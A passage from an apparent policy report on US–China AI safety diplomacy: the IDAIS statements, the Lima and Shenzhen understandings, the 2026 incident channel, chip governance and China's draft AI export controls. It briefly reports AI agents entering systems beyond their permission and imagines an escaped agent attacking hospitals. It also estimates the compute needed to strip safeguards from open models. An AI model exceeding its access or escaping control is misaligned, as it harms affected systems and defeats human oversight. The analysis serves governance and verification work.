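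In 2023, Yao, Zhang, Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell began the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings of Chinese and Western scientists that each end in a joint statement.

| Meeting | Main concern | What the signatories wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of advanced AI | Coordinated global action on research and governance |
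| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic and existential risks | Bans on AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its creators or helps build weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | Loss of control and malicious use | Emergency planning, safety cases and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives people and escapes control | Verifiable red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification |
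| London, April 2026 | Cyber and biological attacks by non-state actors | Testing before release, controls on access and shared warnings |

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Venice, 2024) mentions AI chips as a possible means of verification. It calls on governments and philanthropists to fund verification methods that protect privacy and security. These methods would first let a state check its own developers' claims about their tests and safeguards. Later they might let states check one another, including each other's declarations of large training runs. The statement says comprehensive verification could "eventually" use independent audits, software records and hardware, for example "hardware-enabled mechanisms on AI chips".

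IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* shows that Yao, Zeng, Xue, Zhang and Fu all signed the statement, as did Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu. They wanted an international body that could commit to using verification to enforce safety rules within countries, perhaps by making market access depend on compliance. In the longer term, they wanted an international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe.

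Even so, the sentence on chips endorses hardware governance only weakly. It mentions hardware as one possible method, to be used at some unspecified date, and does not mention Chinese chips, location checks or operating licences. A signatory could agree with it while believing that audits would be enough. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War did some of the early work that led to nuclear treaties. If the comparison holds, the sentence matters mostly because Chinese and American scientists have already agreed that the subject is legitimate.

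The London signatories did not mention chips or checks by one state on another. In the full text, printed in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they say that the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate, and they call for a legal compact between governments and developers on when to test models and delay release. They also want each leading country to build its own capacity to evaluate models. The meeting was about attacks by terrorists and criminals, which governments can do a good deal to prevent on their own, so leaving out chips and checks between states doesn't show that the scientists had given up on the Venice proposals.

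The people who might design such features have at least worked on the same documents. Petrie and colleagues open their flexHEG proposal with a passage from the Beijing statement on catastrophic risk, though the statement's signatories had not endorsed flexHEG. Petrie and Xiao Yajun of Huawei both contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda that scientists drew up in Singapore in May 2026. Yao, Xue and Zhang sat on its steering committee. Casper and Mindermann (2026) stress that its more than 100 contributors all took part as individuals, so Xiao's participation does not commit Huawei to anything.

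### How common the fear is

People choose whether to sign statements, so the number of signatories cannot show what share of Chinese researchers agrees. A survey could, but few surveys on extreme risk have been done with a well-defined sample of Chinese researchers. The survey behind Aarne and Petrie's 10% was international, so its median does not describe the views of Chinese researchers specifically.

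A poll would need careful wording. 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so someone who says that AI 安全 is urgent may be thinking of leaked data. It would be better to ask respondents how likely people are to permanently lose control of AI by a given year, and to ask separately whether foreign inspectors should be able to check Chinese chips. Respondents might also hesitate to criticise a technology that the leadership has made a national priority, particularly if their laboratory depends on state funding, and reported fear would then be an underestimate. They would also be under pressure to oppose foreign inspection, whatever they privately thought.

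Public opinion matters less in China than it would in a democracy because the Politburo does not need to win elections, although it watches public anger closely and might react to a serious accident. A survey of the few hundred scientists whom ministries consult would be a better guide to policy than a survey of the whole population.

The wider Chinese scientific establishment is milder in its statements than the IDAIS signatories. In April 2026, 16 Chinese scientific and technological associations issued a joint initiative on global AI governance. *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework* (Jiang, 2026) summarises its aims as serving the public good, improving well-being and upholding safety while guarding against risks. An official could support all of these aims without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

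### From experts to leaders

Chinese academics have better access to leaders than their lack of formal power suggests. Singer and colleagues explain that universities are a main channel for policy ideas and their presidents are generally party officials. Xi has sent Yao a public letter praising his scientific work. After the 2024 Beijing dialogue, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who the organisers say were enthusiastic. In July 2025, Yao and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. The official accounts do not record which risks they discussed.

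Some of the experts' language also appears in official texts. In 2021 an advisory body that Xue chaired for the science ministry published ethical norms that called for ensuring AI is always under human control. The foreign ministry used almost the same words in its 2023 Initiative, and so did Xi in Shanghai in 2026. The phrase is general enough that officials could have arrived at it by themselves, so we can conclude at most that Xue's committee used it before they did.

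Zheng Nanning, a computer-vision specialist, lectured the Politburo in April 2025. Concordia AI reports that three months later he told the Shanghai conference that AI was showing a capacity to improve itself and that, once it ran its own training, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He had not spoken publicly about such risks before. In September 2026 the standards committee TC260 warned in very similar terms about recursive self-improvement. Nobody outside the room knows whether Zheng made the same point to the Politburo, but the leadership chose a lecturer who evidently takes loss of control seriously.

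Standards bodies turn these worries into technical requirements. TC260's working group on AI safety brought more than 350 people from over 200 organisations to Shanghai in May 2026 to discuss 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Some of those organisations would have to follow the standards, so the group has to weigh scientists' warnings against what companies find convenient.

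Chinese experts have so far not persuaded the government to make major sacrifices for AI safety. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee promised a system to supervise AI safety, which some observers hoped would mean a national institute with the power to test models. Seven months later China launched CnAISDA, which could talk to foreigners but had no power to test models. Scientists have gotten loss of control mentioned in speeches and guidance, but they have not secured a binding limit on how developers train their most capable models.

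Singer and colleagues suggest that a major incident could quickly turn Chinese leaders' attention from promoting AI to managing its risks. They also suggest that these leaders would worry more about a dangerous model from a Chinese laboratory than about a foreign one that most Chinese citizens cannot use. Chinese scientists would then have proposals ready. But if the model was Chinese, the government would probably respond first by tightening domestic control, which does not require any foreign access.

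### Support for features on Chinese chips

No Chinese expert appears to have publicly endorsed governance features on Chinese chips. Yao, Zeng, Xue and Zhang came closest by signing the sentence in the Venice statement. Dong's tamper-evident records would be more convincing if the hardware signed them, because an operator who controls all the software could forge a record. But Dong writes about checks on models and does not propose putting anything in a chip.

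This silence is only weak evidence that the experts are opposed. A scientist who favoured such features would have good reasons to keep quiet, since American export controls have made chips one of the most sensitive subjects in Chinese policy and Chinese regulators have publicly questioned Nvidia about backdoors. An adviser who suggested that foreigners should be able to read a signal from an Ascend chip could lose the access their influence depends on. Most of these scientists also work on models rather than semiconductors, and may not have considered the question in detail. Somebody may have raised it in a closed meeting or a specialist engineering paper.

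CCID is the member of CnAISDA best placed to take up the idea. It describes itself as the lead coordinator of more than 20 organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Singer and colleagues were surprised to find CCID among CnAISDA's founders, and guessed that its role was to provide administrative support or to speak for industrial development. If CCID or CAICT drafted a specification for reporting features, that would be better evidence of Chinese interest than another joint statement by scientists, because both bodies work under the ministry that would probably write the requirement.

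## What China has agreed with the United States

A promise from Xi to an American president commits China's leadership, unlike a warning of catastrophe from Chinese scientists. Xi has made few such promises about AI. The best known concerns nuclear weapons, and the others set up talks and a channel for reporting accidents.

### One sentence on nuclear weapons

Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The White House said they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that military AI carries risks and that countries should develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

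The two governments published separate summaries that state the nuclear commitment in nearly the same words, which suggests that diplomats had settled the wording beforehand. The summaries differ more on technology. The White House wrote that the United States would keep acting to stop others from using advanced American technology against its security. China's summary listed the country's right to development among four "red lines" and reported Xi's criticism of "small yard, high fence", the American slogan for strict controls on a few technologies such as AI chips.

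The Lima commitment is narrower than one the United States had already made. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to match them. The Lima wording covers only the decision. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a leader with six minutes to respond ordered a launch, that would not break the Lima commitment, because a person made the decision. The 2022 promise also covers the warning.

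Xi and Biden did not define human control, so it could mean a long discussion among commanders or one officer approving a machine's recommendation. They also set no penalty for a breach and no means of verification, which would be very difficult because no nuclear power shows its command software to a rival.

Beijing probably gave up very little. The Communist Party reserves the authority to launch nuclear weapons for its top leaders, and it would probably not hand that authority to a machine even if it had no fear of AI catastrophe. A limit on AI in early warning would have been a bigger concession. The Pentagon believes China is developing the ability to launch its missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's missiles land, and software that quickly analysed radar and satellite data would be valuable for that.

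The timing is slightly better evidence of concern. China suspended arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan, yet four months later it agreed to the sentence on AI. Chinese leaders were evidently willing to treat this danger separately from their other disputes with the United States. But the danger was a military accident, which is the AI danger that chip features do least to prevent.

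### The Geneva meeting

The two governments had held one formal meeting on AI before Lima, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed to it in California the previous November. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and the head of the foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese one. The CAC and the industry ministry, two of the agencies that would matter most for Chinese chips, also took part.

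Before the Geneva meeting, American officials said they would not negotiate over their restrictions on technology. At the meeting they raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about the restrictions. Chips were therefore part of the dispute, but neither government reported discussing features that would govern their use. The delegations issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

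The two countries cooperated more easily on nonbinding resolutions at the United Nations that year. In March, China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop the technology.

### China's record on military AI

China's response to other declarations on military AI suggests which kinds of promise it finds easy.

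| Declaration | Content | China's response |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | General call for responsible military use of AI | Endorsed |
| US Political Declaration, 2023 | Principles on testing, legal review and the ability to switch systems off | Did not endorse |
| Seoul, September 2024 | More detailed principles, including the broad promise on nuclear decisions | Attended but did not endorse |
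| A Coruña, February 2026 | Human responsibility, risk assessment and testing | Did not endorse; nor did the United States |

None of these texts is legally binding or provides for inspection, so fear of inspectors cannot explain why China refused some of them. China endorsed the vaguest text but not the more detailed ones. In Seoul it declined to make a broad promise on nuclear decisions, but two months later it made a narrower one to Biden.

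Beijing also had diplomatic reasons to refuse. Washington wrote one of the declarations, and American allies hosted the conferences that produced the others, while China prefers to negotiate through the UN. It has been cautious there too. In December 2023 it abstained on a General Assembly resolution stressing the urgent need to address autonomous weapons. It has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using them, but it defines the unacceptable ones so narrowly that a ban would cover few real weapons. The ban would apply only to weapons that, among other things, cannot be stopped once started, so a drone with a working off switch would be allowed.

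### From Beijing to New York

AI returned to the leaders' agenda when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety. He said such talks were possible because America was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). If he meant it, the United States may lose interest in the talks should China catch up. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the leaders discussed an official dialogue but did not formalise it.

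Relations over AI got worse during the summer. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of training their models on the output of American ones without permission, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Beijing called the charge groundless. On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's lead trade negotiator, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the AI dialogue now existed and that he had proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

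According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry described the session as the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". The foreign ministry had led the Geneva meeting, but now the officials handling AI were also negotiating tariffs, a trade council and an investment council.

The leaders' public remarks on AI before their summit in Washington did not match. On 24 September Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later Xi stood beside him and said that AI must always remain under human control. Roytburg (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Xi's line closely echoed speeches to the UN Security Council the day before and let Beijing present itself as the responsible party. Xi had been using the phrase for years,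 so he did not need to borrow it from those speeches.

### Two texts from one summit

Both governments published the results of the summit on 25 and 26 September. *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (White House, 2026) gives the American version, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, quotes its passage on AI. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) gives the Chinese version of that passage in the seventh of its eight points.

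| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

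The texts agree on all substantive points, though they contain few, but they differ on what to call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese ministry did not use the term, and in November the state news agency Xinhua used it only when reporting what Trump had said.

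The American name also makes the dialogue sound more ambitious than it is. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not only for the far more capable systems researchers mean by it, because he dislikes the older term. A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" could deal entirely with existing hacking tools and chatbots.

Neither text specifies which risks the two countries share. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters that the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Misuse is something people do, so Wang's phrase does not obviously cover an AI system that escapes its developers' control. He also said that the two countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other". Taken literally, this would make it hard for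 either government to propose inspections, because inspections are meant to guard against cheating.

Two days later, a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but regarded the UN as the main channel, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China has therefore not accepted that the two leading AI powers should set the rules between themselves, which most proposals for chip governance would require at the start.

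### How the incident channel might work

The incident channel lets each government warn the other of a serious AI accident. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and started hacking American hospitals, Washington might mistake this for an attack by the Chinese state. Beijing could use the channel to explain promptly what had happened and perhaps help the hospitals stop the agent.

Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at the Tsinghua centre where Xiao Qian is deputy director, told Lim and Kok that the channel could become the first US–China mechanism for managing AI crises. He said it would need designated contacts, a way to classify incidents, and emergency procedures. He thinks it can work without strategic trust, because each side only has to accept that both are vulnerable.

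EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November, two months after the summit, that the governments had still not announced who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could still mistake a technical accident for an attack.

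The reporting threshold matters because AI incidents have become fairly common. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models. A month earlier, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. Under a broad rule, the United States would have to tell China about both incidents. Bessent's September proposal covered only incidents that could threaten national security, and an official could reasonably decide that neither incident met that standard.

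Each government also has a reason to keep quiet, because an alert would reveal that a laboratory had lost control of an AI system and might reveal what the system can do. A cautious official would report only the incidents the other side was going to notice anyway. Earlier hotlines between the two capitals have also been unreliable. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake.

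In a separate arrangement, the two militaries agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes as an acceleration of existing work. The governments have not explained how the memorandum would connect to the AI channel, although in the first minutes of a crisis nobody may know whether a person or a machine caused it.

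### What happened in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next exchange to compare "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He said they were also setting up the direct channel for alerts, but warned that they should have no illusions about their differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

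This was an American account of the agenda. The Chinese ministry's September list covers only risks, benefits and the channel, as EconoTimes notes, so Beijing had not publicly agreed to compare testing methods. If it did agree, Chinese bodies such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory would have plenty to contribute.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's summary, carried in Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi spoke about AI in one sentence, asking both countries to coordinate against its security risks and keep it under human control. Trump listed "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship.

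Bessent described a larger result the next day. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed people "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that no *major* military operation should start without a human involved. Only the first version would affect an air-defence gun that fires automatically at incoming shells, but either would extend the Lima commitment well beyond nuclear weapons.

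Xinhua's summary does not mention any such agreement. Beijing probably wouldn't hide a promise that made Xi look responsible, so Bessent may have made Xi's general remark about human control sound more specific than it was. Alternatively, the leaders may have reached an understanding that their officials had not yet put into words. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted at the end of the month that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

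It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced a separate session, named participants or published a result. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) advertised a 23 November discussion of how the two countries were moving forward with the dialogue and the channel, which suggests that specialists still considered both active. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

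### Chips in the trade talks

Throughout this period, the United States and China argued about AI chips as a matter of trade. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were one of Xi's main requests in Washington. Xi did not get them, and on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including those on Chinese customers who rent computing power in foreign data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) listed chips among the remaining disputes, and *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) reported that analysts expected the new restrictions to test the improvement in relations.

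Bessent said in his CNBC interview that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they built up their own supply. If he is right, Beijing would not concede much on chip features in exchange for access to the H200.

Neither government's published account of the safety talks mentions chips. They do not appear in the eight points from September, Bessent's agenda for November or Xinhua's summary from Shenzhen. Officials may have discussed location checks or metering in private, but neither government has given any sign of it.

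Bessent and He Lifeng lead both the trade talks and the safety talks. If Washington offered better chips in exchange for reporting features, they could start the discussion without creating a new forum. But a proposal to put the same features in Huawei's Ascend chips would also have to involve agencies that have had no visible part in the 2026 talks, above all the industry ministry.

### How much China has accepted

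All of these agreements are at the lowest of the four levels of acceptance, where China makes a statement but changes nothing about its chips.

| Agreement | What China accepted | What Washington can check |
|---|---|---|
| Lima statement, 2024 | People decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Nothing |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | Talks on risks and benefits | Whether Chinese officials attend |
| Incident channel, 2026 | A line for warnings about AI incidents | Whether a warning arrives, but not whether Beijing withheld one |
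| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | On Bessent's account, human involvement in major military operations | Nothing |

The incident channel would require the most from China, since Chinese officials would have to share embarrassing information during a crisis. But they would choose what to share. An exchange of testing methods would also stay on the first level if each country only described its own tests.

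China also had reasons other than fear to agree. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought that Xi had improved his international position through the year's three summits, while Trump had gained little. A government that wanted equal standing with Washington, calmer trade relations and looser chip controls would have accepted the dialogue even if its leaders dismissed the risk of AI catastrophe. The agreements are therefore weak evidence that China's leaders fear such a catastrophe.

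### A first step or a substitute

Supporters of verification can still hope these small agreements will lead to larger ones. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that substance would come only after the two sides had built trust. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stable relations less dependent on the two leaders.

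If China used the incident channel to say that an escaped agent had come from a private company and was no longer running, US officials would want evidence. They might ask for signed records of which model had run on which machines, which is roughly what attestation provides. Because the request would cover only one accident, China could answer without revealing how many chips it owned.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a different sequence to the Security Council in September. According to Roytburg, he wanted countries to begin with narrow bans that everyone could accept, such as one on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. The United States and China have started with alerts, the last step, so they have no commitment yet that anyone could verify.

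The opposite worry is that leaders will treat the channel as enough. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore considers it useful for building confidence and easy to achieve, but he told Lim and Kok that "little will change" in the competition. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Neither claims that the channel will prevent stricter agreements, but a president who wants to do nothing more about AI can point to it when critics ask what he has done.

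A channel that worked well could also weaken Beijing's reasons to accept chip governance. Under the earlier illustrative values, a leadership that puts the risk of catastrophe in a race at 20% will accept an agreement that leaves a residual risk below 10%. If the channel alone reduced the risk of the race to 15%, the residual risk would have to be below about 4%, and few chip features could ensure that. The effect would disappear if the channel raised the chance of avoiding catastrophe by the same proportion under the agreement as in the race.

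So far the record gives more support to the sceptics, because the agreements have not built on one another. The Geneva talks lapsed after one meeting, and in 2026 the two governments set up a new dialogue under different officials. The Lima statement committed both countries to human control over nuclear decisions, but the 2026 texts do not define that control more precisely or provide a way to check it.

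## Misuse by terrorists and criminals as a separate motive

A government can doubt that AI will ever escape human control and still want to keep it away from terrorists. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that this gives rival states something to cooperate on. They expect the United States and China to remain rivals, and even to threaten to sabotage each other's most ambitious AI projects. But they think both would gain from limiting what terrorists can do with AI, just as hostile nuclear powers gained from keeping uranium away from others.

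### An interest that rivals can share

If the United States and China keep a thousand chips from a terrorist group, the balance between them does not change, and neither has to stop training a model or give up a weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues are therefore more hopeful about non-proliferation than about a voluntary pause, which they expect to fail because militaries want the abilities a pause would forbid. In the stability model, the security cost *s* could be close to zero, so even a modest reduction in risk would be worthwhile.

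Terrorists and criminals could do great harm with AI even if it had no aims of its own. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that a similar group could do far worse with an obedient model that explained how to make and spread a pathogen, because a pathogen copies itself once released. They also describe an attack on the power grid in which someone hacks digital thermostats and switches them on and off every few minutes, causing surges that burn out transformers that can take years to replace. Such attacks may be hard to trace, so a state might blame its rival for a gang's attack.

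Hendrycks and colleagues define rogue actors as "terrorist groups and small pariah states". Beijing would probably accept only the first half of that definition, since their example of a state that steals through hacking is North Korea, China's treaty ally. Each government's safety from terrorists also depends partly on the most careless country that has a capable model, because a terrorist needs just one supplier. If China guards its models and chips perfectly but an American company does not, Chinese cities are not much safer.

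### Non-state actors in China's export rules

Chinese diplomats have warned since 2023 that terrorists might misuse AI, and Xi told Trump in September 2026 that their countries could jointly prevent its "misuse and abuse" (Stan 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). A draft rule published three weeks later is better evidence of this concern, because companies have to act on it.

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of export bans and restrictions. They would ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities. In answers published that day, the commerce ministry's spokesperson said that if "non-state actors or malicious entities" (非国家行为体或恶意实体) obtained the malicious-code technology, they could harm China's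 security and the common security of humanity. The ministries would also ban exports of certain technologies involving pathogens, for which the spokesperson cited biosecurity. Public consultation ran until 15 November, but since the day the draft appeared, companies have had to register before exporting any listed technology.

The ministry that would handle any trade of chip features for American technology has thus cited non-state actors as a reason for a rule. According to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), the ministry also spoke of preventing loss of control over technologies and their "improper proliferation". This is the language of weapons control, though a ministry might use it to make an ordinary trade restriction look respectable.

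The American company Anthropic released its Mythos model in April 2026, and the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks raised concern about AI at high levels in both the United States and China, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Mythos worried Beijing but also prompted Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions. A government afraid of criminal hackers might want such a model to find flaws in its own software first, but so might a government afraid of American hackers, so the reaction to Mythos is little evidence of which threat Beijing had in mind.

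### What chip features can block

Location checks fit this motive well. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about eight months before American prosecutors broke it up in 2025. The smugglers falsified shipping papers to hide the chips' destination. If timing challenges had revealed that the chips were in the wrong country, the false papers would have been much less useful.

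But a check only produces a report, and someone has to act on it. Aarne and Petrie expect governments to punish resellers by blocking further sales or imposing sanctions, but they point out that the people most likely to misuse AI are the least likely to respond to such pressure. A determined group that already has chips can move them beyond the authorities' reach. Sellers would therefore have to vet buyers before the sale, which a chip cannot do for them.

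Chips that enforce rules could do more. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a chip might work only near a trusted landmark, or stop working when its licence expired after it was reported stolen. It might also run only approved models with their safeguards in place, or block some kinds of hazardous biological data. But no chip can reliably detect malicious intent, because a security engineer and a criminal may ask a model to find the same security flaw in the same program, and the chip performs the same computation for both.

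### How few chips misuse needs

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, but running or adapting one that someone else has released takes very few. The October draft's definition of a restricted model provides a convenient example size. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the annex item by item, reports that a model would count as restricted if it had at least 2 trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, or ranked among the world's ten most capable.

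Suppose a Chinese company trains an open model that just reaches the first two thresholds. It uses 50,000 chips, as many as Meituan used for LongCat-2.0, and each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Training then takes

10²⁶ ÷ (50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 58 days

Someone who downloads the finished model mainly needs enough memory to hold it. If the weights are compressed to half a byte per parameter, they take up 1,000 gigabytes. Eight Nvidia H200 chips, which fit in one server, have 1,128 gigabytes of memory.

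Adapting the model, for instance to remove its safeguards, takes slightly more hardware. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, so tuning all 2 trillion parameters on ten million tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, about a millionth of the original training. Methods that adjust only a small set of added parameters would let the tuning fit on roughly two servers.

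| Task | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model | 50,000 | 58 days |
| Adapt it on ten million tokens | 16 | About 5 hours, or 2 days at a tenth of the speed |
| Run it | 8 | Available once loaded |

Sixteen chips are one in every 250,000 of the AI cards shipped in China in 2025, and they would fit in a van. Existing models also need far fewer chips to run than to train. DeepSeek reported training V3, the open model it released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, and a single server with eight H200s can run it. The price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, also fell more than 280-fold in about two years, according to an estimate cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox*.

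Some kinds of misuse need many chips. One copy of a model might be enough to help plan the release of a pathogen, but a gang that wanted thousands of AI agents probing the networks of hospitals and banks at once would need far more computing power. It might well rent that power, and cloud companies could catch some of these customers by checking their identities and looking for unusual workloads.

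Aarne and Petrie would leave consumer graphics chips ungoverned, although they acknowledge that malicious actors could adapt and run models on small numbers of them. They think such actors would be unlikely to obtain a powerful model's weights, because governed chips could keep the weights inside approved data centres. This reasoning works for closed models, but governed chips cannot contain weights that a developer has already published.

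### Open models under the October draft

Chinese companies publish the weights of many AI models. An industry ministry official said in July 2026 that total downloads of Chinese open models had passed 10 billion, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). The figure counts downloads rather than users, but there are far too many copies for anyone to trace them all.

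Hendrycks and colleagues argue that whether to release a dual-use technology depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. Web browsers get frequent security updates, so their makers may benefit from a widely available model that finds bugs. But power stations and waterworks often run software that nobody has updated for years, and developing a cure takes much longer than releasing a new pathogen. They conclude that access to AI capable of engineering weapons of mass destruction must be restricted. Fu Ying, CnAISDA's main public voice, puts more weight on the defenders, since openness helps people find faults.

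*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues against restriction on different grounds, warning that users may move to smuggled chips and unmonitored services if governments close off open models without offering a supervised alternative. Closing the weights doesn't fully prevent misuse either, since researchers removed the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to customers. The case against restriction is good for ordinary users in poorer countries but weaker for terrorists, because a company that keeps its weights can at least monitor a customer's requests and close the account.

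The Chinese ministries mostly chose openness in October. The draft does not cover technology that is already public. New open releases that contain restricted technology would receive automatic licences, which the ministry's spokesperson said it would issue almost as soon as a company applied (即报即出). Within a week, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and could release models openly and license them overseas, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). The announcement included no mention of testing the models for dangerous abilities.

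The ministry that warned about non-state actors would therefore quickly approve the releases that such actors could use most freely. The ban on malicious-code technology might cover a tool built for hacking. But the spokesperson did not explain how officials should classify a general model that can write malware as well as ordinary text and software, and most of the danger in open models comes from such general abilities.

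### Safety or leakage

Reports of tighter limits on Chinese models began in the summer. Officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). They also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. The possible restrictions covered unreleased models, according to AsiaOne. In July, Rebecca Arcesati could not tell whether such plans were motivated by safety or by concern about leaking know-how, but the October draft makes the motive easier to guess.

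| Proposed treatment | Keeps AI from criminals | Keeps know-how in China |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on exporting malicious-code technology | Yes | Partly |
| Ban on exporting models trained on China's "core data" | Hardly | Yes |
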